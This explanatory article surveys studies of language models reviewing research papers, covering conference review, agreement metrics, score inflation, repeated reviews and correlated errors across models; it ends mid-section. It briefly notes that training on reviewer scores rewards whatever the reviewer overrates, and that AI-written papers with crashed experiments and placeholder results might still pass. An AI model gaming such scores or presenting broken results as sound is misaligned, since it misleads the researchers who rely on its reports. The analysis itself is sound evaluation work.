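# Language models as reviewers of AI-generated research: agreement with experts and known failures

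## What an LLM reviewer does and what it is measured against

An LLM reviewer is a large language model (LLM), alone or inside a larger program, that reads a research paper and returns criticisms, scores or a decision. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that models began to produce credible reviews of whole manuscripts around 2023. At first, people wrote those manuscripts. AI systems now run experiments and write papers too. They finish a paper in hours, while a conference takes about three months to decide on one, so LLM reviewers are used to keep up. Whether they can replace experts depends on what expert reviewers do and what counts as matching them.

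### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, especially the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit a finished paper, and the organizers assign it to several other researchers. At ICLR, three to five people review each paper (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*). Each reviewer writes a summary, lists strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and then gives numerical scores.

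Three of the scores rate separate qualities, each of which ICML has defined on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Soundness measures whether the methods hold up and the evidence supports the central claims. Presentation covers the writing and the discussion of how the work relates to earlier research. Contribution is the value of the work to its field, which ICML's 2026 form splits into significance and originality. Reviewers also give an overall rating and their confidence in it. NeurIPS introduced the three narrower scores to help the area chair understand the reasons for the overall rating.

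The area chair is a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers. After the authors reply to the reviews and the reviewers have a chance to change their scores, the area chair weighs everything, rather than just averaging the scores, and recommends acceptance or rejection. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, the area chairs' judgment largely determines the program. An LLM reviewer can therefore match the reviewers' average score and still get the decision wrong, or vice versa.

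Most comparisons use ICLR because it publishes its reviews and decisions even for rejected papers. In 2026 it had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of submissions but 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, since many authors withdrew. A program that rejected every paper would be right 73% of the time across all submissions and 61% of the time across papers that reached a decision, so the baseline for accuracy depends on which papers a study includes.

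Conferences use different rating scales, so a 6 is borderline at ICLR but the highest possible rating at ICML. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 23% of their scores after the authors replied, and that the average rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15. The public site shows only the final scores, which follow an exchange that an LLM reviewer has not seen if it reads the paper alone.

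### Where the reviewer fits in an AI research system

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, one system that produces AI-generated papers, meaning papers whose experiments and text come mainly from an AI system. It first proposes research ideas and searches the literature to discard those too close to existing work. It then writes and runs code. Several versions of an experiment run in parallel, the system tries to repair those that crash, and a language model picks the most promising version to develop further at the end of each stage. The system uses the notes and plots from these runs to write a paper in the usual conference format, looks up works to cite, and revises the text before an LLM reviewer reads it.

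An LLM reviewer can serve three purposes, and each requires something different of its scores. One is screening, or deciding which papers deserve a person's time. Yamada and colleagues did this by hand for a workshop submission, filtering the output at each stage until three manuscripts remained. When an LLM does the screening, the cutoff has to be in the right place, because an expert will spend hours on each bad paper that scores above it.

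An LLM reviewer can also be used to choose among drafts of the same paper. Only the order of the scores matters for this, so scoring every draft two points too high doesn't change the choice.

The third use is measuring whether the research system improves. Yamada and colleagues used their reviewer this way, to compare papers written with newer models or with more computation. A constant error cancels out of such a comparison, but if the error grows as the prose gets smoother, the system would seem to improve when only its writing had. Errors matter even more when the score becomes a training signal, because training then rewards whatever the reviewer overrates. Wu and colleagues describe CycleReviewer, a model whose developers trained it to mimic human scores and then used its scores to reward a second model for writing papers.

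### Measuring agreement

*Agreement* can mean several things, and a reviewer can do perfectly on one measure and badly on another. In a made-up example, five papers are scored from 1 to 10, and the conference accepts those with a human score of 6 or more.

| Paper | Human score | LLM score | Conference decision | LLM decision, same cutoff | LLM's predicted chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
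| A | 3 | 5 | reject | reject | 30% |
| B | 4 | 6 | reject | accept | 50% |
| C | 5 | 7 | reject | accept | 60% |
| D | 6 | 8 | accept | accept | 80% |
| E | 7 | 9 | accept | accept | 90% |

Researchers most often report the correlation. With $h_i$ for the human score of paper $i$, $m_i$ for the LLM score, and bars for averages, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

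Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is exactly 1 even though every LLM score is two points too high. The formula subtracts the average from each set of scores, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. Stretching the scale doesn't change the correlation either.

The mean absolute difference brings the level back:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert m_i-h_i\rvert$$

For the five papers, this measure is 2. It doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell papers apart. A reviewer that gave all five papers a 5 would get 1.2, which looks better, but its scores would be useless for comparing them. The measure also ignores whether scores are too high or too low. Here the errors are all too high. Giving papers higher scores than human reviewers do is called score inflation.

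The obvious remedy is to subtract two points. That is calibration in its most common sense here: adjusting a reviewer so that its scores match a human reference, and checking on other papers that they do. Developers can also rewrite the instructions or train the model on past reviews. Wu and colleagues list a model, OpenReviewer, that learned from 79,000 expert reviews. Conferences have long done something similar to people. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, split the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ into three parts:

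$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is one reviewer's habitual generosity or harshness, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Calibration removes $b_j$ but not $\epsilon_{ij}$, and a $b_j$ estimated on human-written papers may be wrong for AI-generated ones.

Decisions need other measures. Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that match, rewards a reviewer for rejecting everything when most papers fail. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two groups:

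$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{accepted papers the LLM accepts}}{\text{all accepted papers}}+\frac{\text{rejected papers the LLM rejects}}{\text{all rejected papers}}\right)$$

In the example, the LLM reviewer accepts both papers that humans accepted but rejects only one of the three that humans rejected. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its false-accept rate, the share of human-rejected papers it accepts, is two in three.

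Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how common good papers are. Suppose only 5% of the papers in a pool are good, which could easily be true of mass-produced papers. If a reviewer correctly judges 90% of the good papers and 90% of the bad ones, about two thirds of the papers it accepts will still be bad.

The area under the curve (AUC) avoids choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly picked accepted paper gets a higher LLM score than a randomly picked rejected one, with ties counting half. With $A$ for the accepted papers and $R$ for the rejected ones,

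$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\lvert A\rvert\,\lvert R\rvert}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{r\in R}\left(\mathbf 1[m_a>m_r]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[m_a=m_r]\right)$$

Here it is 1, because D and E score higher than the rest. It doesn't show where to set the cutoff, which screening requires.

The last column of the table brings in the other meaning of calibration. A reviewer that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, among the papers to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% get in. People are bad at this. At NeurIPS 2021 authors put their papers' chances at about 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8%. The two kinds of calibration are independent: taking two points off every score does nothing to a predicted probability. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, where $p_i$ is the prediction and $o_i$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection:

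$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The LLM reviewer's five predictions score 0.15, against 0.24 for a forecaster that gives every paper the true average chance of 40%. Yet the LLM reviewer is overconfident, since it expects 62% of the papers to be accepted, while the other forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between papers. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to distinguish between papers, so it doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

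### The human reference is noisy

All five measures treat the human verdict as correct. In 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent such verdicts are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees deciding at random, at the same acceptance rates, would have disagreed on about 35%. The two average scores for a paper correlated at about 0.58. If the conference had run its review again, around half of the accepted papers would have been different.

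Agreement between committees had not obviously worsened since the smaller experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran in 2014, where the correlation was 0.55 and the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. These counts also show why plain accuracy is a poor measure. The second committee matched the first committee's decisions on 123 papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have matched just as many, because the first committee rejected 123. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two, at about 0.67 for the second committee and 0.5 for the program.

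Cortes and Lawrence attributed the noise in review scores mostly to differences of opinion. After correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer usually was, they found that about half of the remaining variation was particular to the individual reviewer. Some of that is no doubt carelessness, but reviewers also differ in expertise and in what they find interesting, and a field may want to keep those differences.

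An LLM reviewer that correlates at 0.58 with a committee's scores agrees with it about as well as a second committee would. Yamada and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they set their Automated Reviewer's decisions beside the 2021 experiment. The standard is modest, since two committees that agree at this level still differ on half of the program. A higher correlation is also possible. If each committee's average is a shared judgment of quality plus independent noise, and two committees correlate at $R$, then a reviewer whose scores matched the shared judgment exactly would correlate with either of them at $\sqrt{R}$. With $R = 0.58$, that is about 0.76. An LLM reviewer could therefore beat human consistency by being less noisy than a committee, without any insight that the committees lack.

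### Matching experts and being right

Cortes and Lawrence write that "consistency does not imply correctness." If two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and be wrong, and an LLM reviewer that had learned to count references would agree with them.

There is no definitive list of papers that deserved acceptance, so Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with later citations, a crude measure of quality. Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, scores had no detectable correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Human scores therefore seem to be more informative about weak papers than strong ones, so an LLM reviewer fitted to them may be more useful for screening out weak papers than for picking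 out the best.

A model's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans supply the scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that two groups of people had already rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the group, so the crowdworkers were consistently measuring something else rather than answering at random. News summaries are much simpler than research papers, so these numbers will not transfer, but a reliable panel may still be the wrong reference for reviews of research.

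Expert ratings, even from the right experts, validate a system's scores only for the qualities those experts rated. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, give the example of SurGE, a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys. Its developers checked its scores for structure and content against expert rankings, but that check does not validate its separate judgments of whether citations are accurate. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for reviews, which need one test for usefulness to an author and another for detecting a known error.

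Conference scores have this gap. ICLR asks reviewers to judge whether a paper supports its claims, but tells them they need not read the supplementary material, which is where code usually goes. A human soundness score may therefore rest on the manuscript alone. This presumably works tolerably well when reviewers can assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe. But suppose an AI system wrote the paper, and its main experiment crashed and left placeholder numbers behind. If the text reads well, human reviewers may still give it a 6, and an LLM reviewer that also gives it a 6 would agree with them perfectly.

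## Agreement with past conference decisions

The easiest way to test an LLM reviewer is to give it papers that a conference has already judged and count how often it reaches the same decision. Yamada and colleagues used this method to test the Automated Reviewer, the program they built to grade the AI Scientist's papers. All the test papers had human authors.

### How the Automated Reviewer works

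The program runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It extracts a paper's text from the PDF, without the figures, and puts it into a prompt with NeurIPS's reviewer guidelines. The prompt describes the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. The model fills in the same kind of form as a human reviewer and adds a preliminary decision.

The program repeats this five times with the same prompt, and the reviews differ only because the model's output is partly random. The same model then receives all five reviews and acts as an area chair, with instructions to be "critical and cautious" and look for consensus. It writes a combined review, or meta-review, with the final decision. The model never searches the literature or sees experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues left out the logs because human reviewers usually judge only the finished paper.

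The program was tested on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025. The model's training data ended before the 2025 decisions, so it could not have memorized them. The human baseline came from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee's decisions were treated as the truth, and the other committee was scored against them. Of the 764 papers that were not withdrawn, the first committee accepted 206. The second accepted 99 of those, plus 96 that the first had rejected.

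| Measure | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Plain accuracy of rejecting everything | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False-accept rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Missed acceptances | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

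### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Balanced accuracy combines the two error rates in the bottom rows, so it can't show which kind of error a reviewer makes more often. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, but accepted few that the other committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer rejected few of the accepted papers but accepted about half of the rejected ones.

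Suppose a research system produces 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. At its pre-cutoff error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 405 of the 900 bad ones. A reviewer with the human committee's error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones. Good papers would make up 17% of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances and 24% of the human-like reviewer's.

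Which is better depends on whether experts check the accepted papers. The Automated Reviewer accepts 35 more good papers but also 252 more bad ones, or about seven for each extra good paper. If experts read everything it accepts, this could be worthwhile, because they would read 488 papers instead of 1,000 and lose only 17 good ones. If nobody checks, five out of six accepted papers would be bad.

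The example applies error rates measured on ICLR submissions to the new pool, where they may differ. Crude papers are easy to reject, which would lower the false-accept rate. When the AI Scientist used 2024 models to write 101 papers on one machine-learning topic, the Automated Reviewer gave none of them more than 4 out of 10. Well-written papers with broken experiments could raise the false-accept rate, since the Automated Reviewer reads only the text.

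Part of the problem is that the Automated Reviewer accepts papers too readily. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 58% of the earlier papers and 66% of the 2025 papers, whereas ICLR accepted 35% and 44%. In a smaller test with one review per paper, Yamada and colleagues made it stricter by adding one sentence to the prompt, telling it to reject when unsure. The false-accept rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but missed acceptances rose from 0.15 to 0.41, and balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. An instruction to accept when unsure raised the false-accept rate to 0.88.

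The researchers kept the original prompt because the stricter one didn't meaningfully improve results. For screening, though, the stricter prompt looks much better. In the 1,000-paper example, it would accept 59 good papers and 162 bad ones, slightly better than the human rates. The small test's results may be too optimistic, since the full five-review program had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 there but only 0.69 on the larger set.

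The choice of model affected the acceptance threshold even more. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o accepted only 3% of them, but it also rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

### Does it match human reviewers?

Yamada and colleagues describe the Automated Reviewer as "performing on par with human reviewers." Sakana AI, where several of them work, wrote that the results suggest the tool is "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new papers.

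The balanced accuracies are close and do not differ significantly, but with samples of 876 and 412 papers, the true gap on the 2025 set could still be about five percentage points in either direction.

The F1 score, on which the Automated Reviewer seems to beat humans, is a poor basis for the comparison. It combines the share of good papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its accepted papers that are good:

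$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct acceptances, $FP$ the number of false acceptances and $FN$ the number of missed acceptances. F1 rises when a pool contains a larger share of acceptable papers, even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same. ICLR accepted 44% of the 2025 test papers, while the first NeurIPS committee accepted 27% of its pool. A program that accepted every paper would get an F1 of 0.61 on the 2025 set, which is also above the human score of 0.49. At the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the Automated Reviewer's two sets of error rates would give F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.51, which removes most of its lead.

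Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two pools differ and that this could explain the higher F1. They had little choice but to use different pools, because only ICLR publishes all its decisions and only NeurIPS has recently run an experiment with two committees.

The different acceptance rates also distort the error rates, because a committee that accepts more papers will make more false acceptances and miss fewer good papers. As a rough correction, suppose the two committees' opinions of a paper follow a joint normal distribution, with the correlation (about 0.5) that reproduces the NeurIPS counts. If both committees accepted 44% of papers, the false-accept rate would be about 0.29, and each would miss about 37% of the papers the other accepted. The Automated Reviewer's false-accept rate of 0.52 is still much higher, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests.

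The test may also have been too easy. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public dataset the papers came from contains versions already revised in response to the reviews. Accepted papers also get a final version after the decision, so some of what distinguishes them may be a result of acceptance. The drop in balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66 after the training cutoff may be a sign of memorization, but it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

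The evidence indicates that the Automated Reviewer separated accepted from rejected papers about as well as a second committee would, but with a much more lenient cutoff. The claim that it is as reliable as human reviewers goes beyond this evidence, especially for AI-generated papers.

### Newer models on ICLR 2026

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A hundred were orals, the few accepted papers that the conference picks for a talk. Another hundred were accepted as posters and a hundred were rejected, all matched by topic. The researchers removed the decisions from the PDFs, turned off web search and gave each model the same ICLR-style instructions. Each model reviewed each paper once. The median scores were:

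| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but only the human scores distinguished orals from posters. This comparison is a bit unfair to the models, since the area chairs saw the human scores when they chose the orals. A single LLM score also had to be an even number, while an average of several human scores can fall between even numbers. Even so, one score from any of these models isn't a reliable way to find the best of several acceptable papers.

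The reported test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers rather than 300, so the exact significance levels are doubtful. If the tests covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, the statistics imply an AUC of 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude and 0.69 for Gemini.

Gemini ranked the papers less accurately than the other two models, and its scores were also too high. Its median score for rejected papers was 6, just above the acceptance threshold on ICLR's scale, so it would accept at least half of them.

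Score inflation like this is common but not universal. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models scored papers too high, especially weak ones. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point below it on both ICLR sets. The gaps also tended to be larger for machine-learning systems and causal reasoning than for neuroscience, so subtracting one constant from all of a model's scores would leave them too high in some fields and too low in others.

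A model's scores can be too high on average and still be useful. Fichtl and colleagues collected 50 ICLR 2026 papers in the versions reviewers first saw. Human reviewers gave them 4.3 on average and GPT-5 gave them 6.8, but GPT-5's scores still correlated with the human averages at 0.62. That is close to the correlation of 0.58 between the two NeurIPS committees, though with 50 papers GPT-5's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9, and their scores had no significant correlation with the human ones, so changing the cutoff for acceptance would correct GPT-5's results but not theirs.

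### An alignment score above the human baseline

The strongest result in favor of LLM reviewers comes from Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*. They had several models review 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and measured how close the scores came to human ones:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \lvert s_{\text{reviewer}} - s_{\text{human}} \rvert$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For each paper, the study set aside one human reviewer, averaged the others' scores to get $s_{\text{human}}$, and compared both the LLM and the reviewer it had set aside with this average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, which means it was off by a little over one point on a ten-point scale. Individual humans scored 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

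A reviewer can do well on this measure by always giving a middling score, because the measure is one minus the mean absolute difference. Claude's higher alignment is therefore weak evidence that it is a better reviewer than a typical human. Based on the average human scores that Fichtl and colleagues report for accepted and rejected papers at the same conference, a program that gave every paper a 4.4 would have an estimated alignment of about 0.89 in a pool that is half accepted, slightly better than Claude's. The same calculation gives roughly 0.845 for an individual human, close to the measured 0.835, so the estimate is probably not far off.

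Human reviewers do badly on this measure because they disagree with each other. A reviewer who gives a paper a 2 when the others give it a 6 takes a large penalty, even if the 2 is right.

The ranking of the three models also depends largely on how high each one scores papers in general. Across the 504 papers, GPT-5.5 gave an average score of 3.6, Claude 4.7 and Gemini 5.3, so Claude's average was the closest to human scores.

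Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report two measures that give no credit for scoring every paper the same. Claude's scores had an AUC of 0.71 for predicting the actual decisions, where 0.5 is chance. For the second measure, they fitted a curve that turns each score into a probability of acceptance and tested it on papers left out of the fitting. The Brier score was 0.215 for Claude, 0.238 for Gemini and 0.243 for GPT-5.5, against 0.250 for predicting 50% every time. Claude's scores therefore contain some information about which papers are accepted, but much less than "better than human" suggests.

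### Scoring papers one at a time or in pairs

If models are bad at calibrating scores, pairwise comparison may work better. The model reads two papers and picks the better one, and a program turns many such choices into a ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared this method with ordinary scoring on papers from ICLR 2025. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it only titles and abstracts.

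For the ranking they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If papers $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison its new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two equally rated papers, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Beating a much higher-rated paper earns more. After about ten comparisons per paper, Huang and Zhou stretched the ratings so that the worst paper got a 1 and the best got a 10.

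They counted a paper as accepted if its score was at least 6, and measured agreement with human scores by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, so a value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison first used 232 papers chosen to cover the full range of human scores, then all 11,513 scored submissions.

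| Measure | One at a time | Pairwise (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores, 232 papers | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Share of papers below the cutoff that it rejects, 232 papers | 4% | 66% |
| Kappa, 232 papers | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Kappa, all submissions | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Kappa, all submissions, adjusted cutoff | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Individual scoring and pairwise comparison ranked papers about equally well, but nearly all the individual scores were above the cutoff, so that method rejected almost no papers. The last row shows the results after Huang and Zhou moved each method's cutoff to reject the same share of papers as the human scores did. Individual scoring then did better than pairwise comparison, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Pairwise comparison had helped by spreading the scores out, and part of that spread came from stretching the scores to fit the 1–10 scale.

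Nobody knows in advance what share of a new pool of papers deserves rejection, so the adjustment can help diagnose the methods' errors but isn't a procedure for reviewing new papers. On the full set, neither method was right more often than a program that rejects every paper, with or without the adjustment. A stronger model that reads whole papers might do better.

Some evidence favors pairwise comparison over ratings for picking out the top papers. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports that many pairwise comparisons identified high-impact papers much better than ratings did, and that the resulting acceptances overlapped with human ones about as much as two human committees' do. Ties in the ratings probably explain part of the difference. Of Huang and Zhou's 232 papers, 87 shared the highest individual score, so the scores could not identify a top 20. But the papers that won the comparisons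 in *From Replication to Redesign* were less novel in topic and came from a smaller set of prestigious institutions than those that humans chose.

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model to compare papers rather than only prompting it to. It reports leading results in ranking papers and predicting acceptance, including on collections of papers not used in training.

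Pairwise comparison suits choosing among drafts of AI-generated papers, but it is poorly suited to screening them, because some paper always ranks first even if the whole pool is worthless. The comparisons would have to include papers of known quality to show whether the top-ranked paper is any good.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find LLM reviewers better than humans, some find them about equal, and others find their scores unrelated to human scores. Some of this variation comes from how the studies measure agreement. GPT-5's scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample correlate well with human scores but are 2.5 points too high on average. That gap would limit their alignment to at most about 0.75 under Macharla Vasu and colleagues' formula, well below the 0.835 for individual humans.

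The choice of model matters at least as much. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six models the same 504 papers and the same prompt, and the average scores ranged from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL. Even models from the same developer can differ a lot. GPT-5 gave much higher scores than human reviewers in one study, and GPT-5.4 gave slightly lower scores than them in another, though the studies also used different prompts and papers. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and anyone who changes the model should recheck the cutoff.

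Another reason is the choice of human panel, including its size. Huang and Zhou estimate that a single ICLR 2025 reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.33, and that the average of about four reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.66. Correlations grow with the square root of reliability, so the same LLM reviewer's scores would correlate about 1.4 times as strongly with the average as with a single reviewer's score.

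This can make a model look better than humans if a study compares the model with the average but compares humans only with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examined this in software engineering, where researchers use models to rate things like code summaries. They compared each human rater with the combined rating of the others, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did. On three benchmarks, the best models from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall. Some models still seemed to beat humans on the items that raters disagreed about most. But when a human rater took the model's place, that person showed the same kind of advantage on code summaries, so the advantage there came at least partly from how He and colleagues selected the items.

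A model's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily agree with them more. In Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers on news summaries, making the model 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never rose above about 0.05. The experts' scores didn't predict the crowdworkers' scores any better.

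The last reason is the spread of quality among the papers, since it is easier to agree about a terrible paper and an excellent one than about two mediocre ones. When Huang and Zhou went from 232 papers spread across the whole scale to all submissions, most of which were near the borderline, the best rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.20. Kappa for the pairwise method fell from 0.27 to 0.08, even though the share of acceptable papers hardly changed. A third of the papers in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's sample were orals, compared with under 2% of the papers they drew from, so their models probably had an easier task than they would at a real conference.

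Papers from a single AI system may be more alike than a conference's submissions, because the same models write them all in the same format. If so, an LLM reviewer's agreement with experts on those papers would be lower than the ICLR figures, even if it judged each paper just as well.

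## Repeated reviews and panels of models

Conferences ask several people to review each paper because a single reviewer's opinion is unreliable. Extra reviews are easy to get from language models, either by running one model repeatedly, as the Automated Reviewer does to produce five reviews, or by using several models. Either way, the panel gets closer to expert judgment only to the extent that its reviews contain different mistakes.

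### How much error averaging removes

Suppose $n$ reviewers score a paper, and reviewer $k$'s error $e_k$ is the gap between that reviewer's score and the score experts would settle on. Each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

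The last term shrinks as the panel grows, but $\rho\sigma^2$ stays the same however many reviewers there are. If a single reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of several reviews has these:

| Number of reviews | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

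Eight independent reviewers would reduce the error by almost two thirds. With a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, eight would reduce it by a quarter, and adding more would help very little. Repeated runs of one model are probably closer to the last column, since they share the same training and prompt and differ only by chance.

The formula covers errors that vary from paper to paper. Averaging doesn't remove constant score inflation, but calibration can. Calibration can't correct a shared tendency to overrate particular papers unless someone knows which papers they are.

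### Ten reviews from one model

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured how much a model's score changes by chance. They collected nearly 14,000 LLM reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, repeating each review ten times under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did so for just over 30%.

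Voss seems too harsh in treating these results as a failure at the most basic task of a reviewer, because ten identical scores is a demanding test. If all papers were equally hard to score, a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores for only 57% of them. Scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Human reviewers of the same paper differ from each other much more.

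A one-point change in score still matters when a paper is close to the cutoff. It also matters when a research system scores twenty drafts once each and keeps the best, because the winner may have scored highest by chance. Repeating the reviews helps in both cases, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate.

Huang and Zhou tested whether repetition also brings scores closer to human ones. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on the abstracts of 230 ICLR 2025 papers. Averaging two runs raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.46, and adding a third did not raise it further. The gain from the second run is surprisingly large, since the model's scores varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. This is probably because the model gave most papers nearly the same score, so small random differences could change their ranking.

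Averaging more runs didn't improve the decisions. With the cutoff at 6, Cohen's kappa stayed at about 0.05 because almost every score was above the cutoff in every run.

### Shared errors across models

A panel of different models should do better than one model run repeatedly, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A panel made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than it seems.

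In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in peer review, where papers have no known answers, unlike leaderboard questions. They used two sets of data. The first was all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. An AI-text detector had labeled 15,899 of these reviews (21%) as AI-generated. The second came from a simulation in which review programs running on GPT-5.1 and Claude reviewed 60 of the papers.

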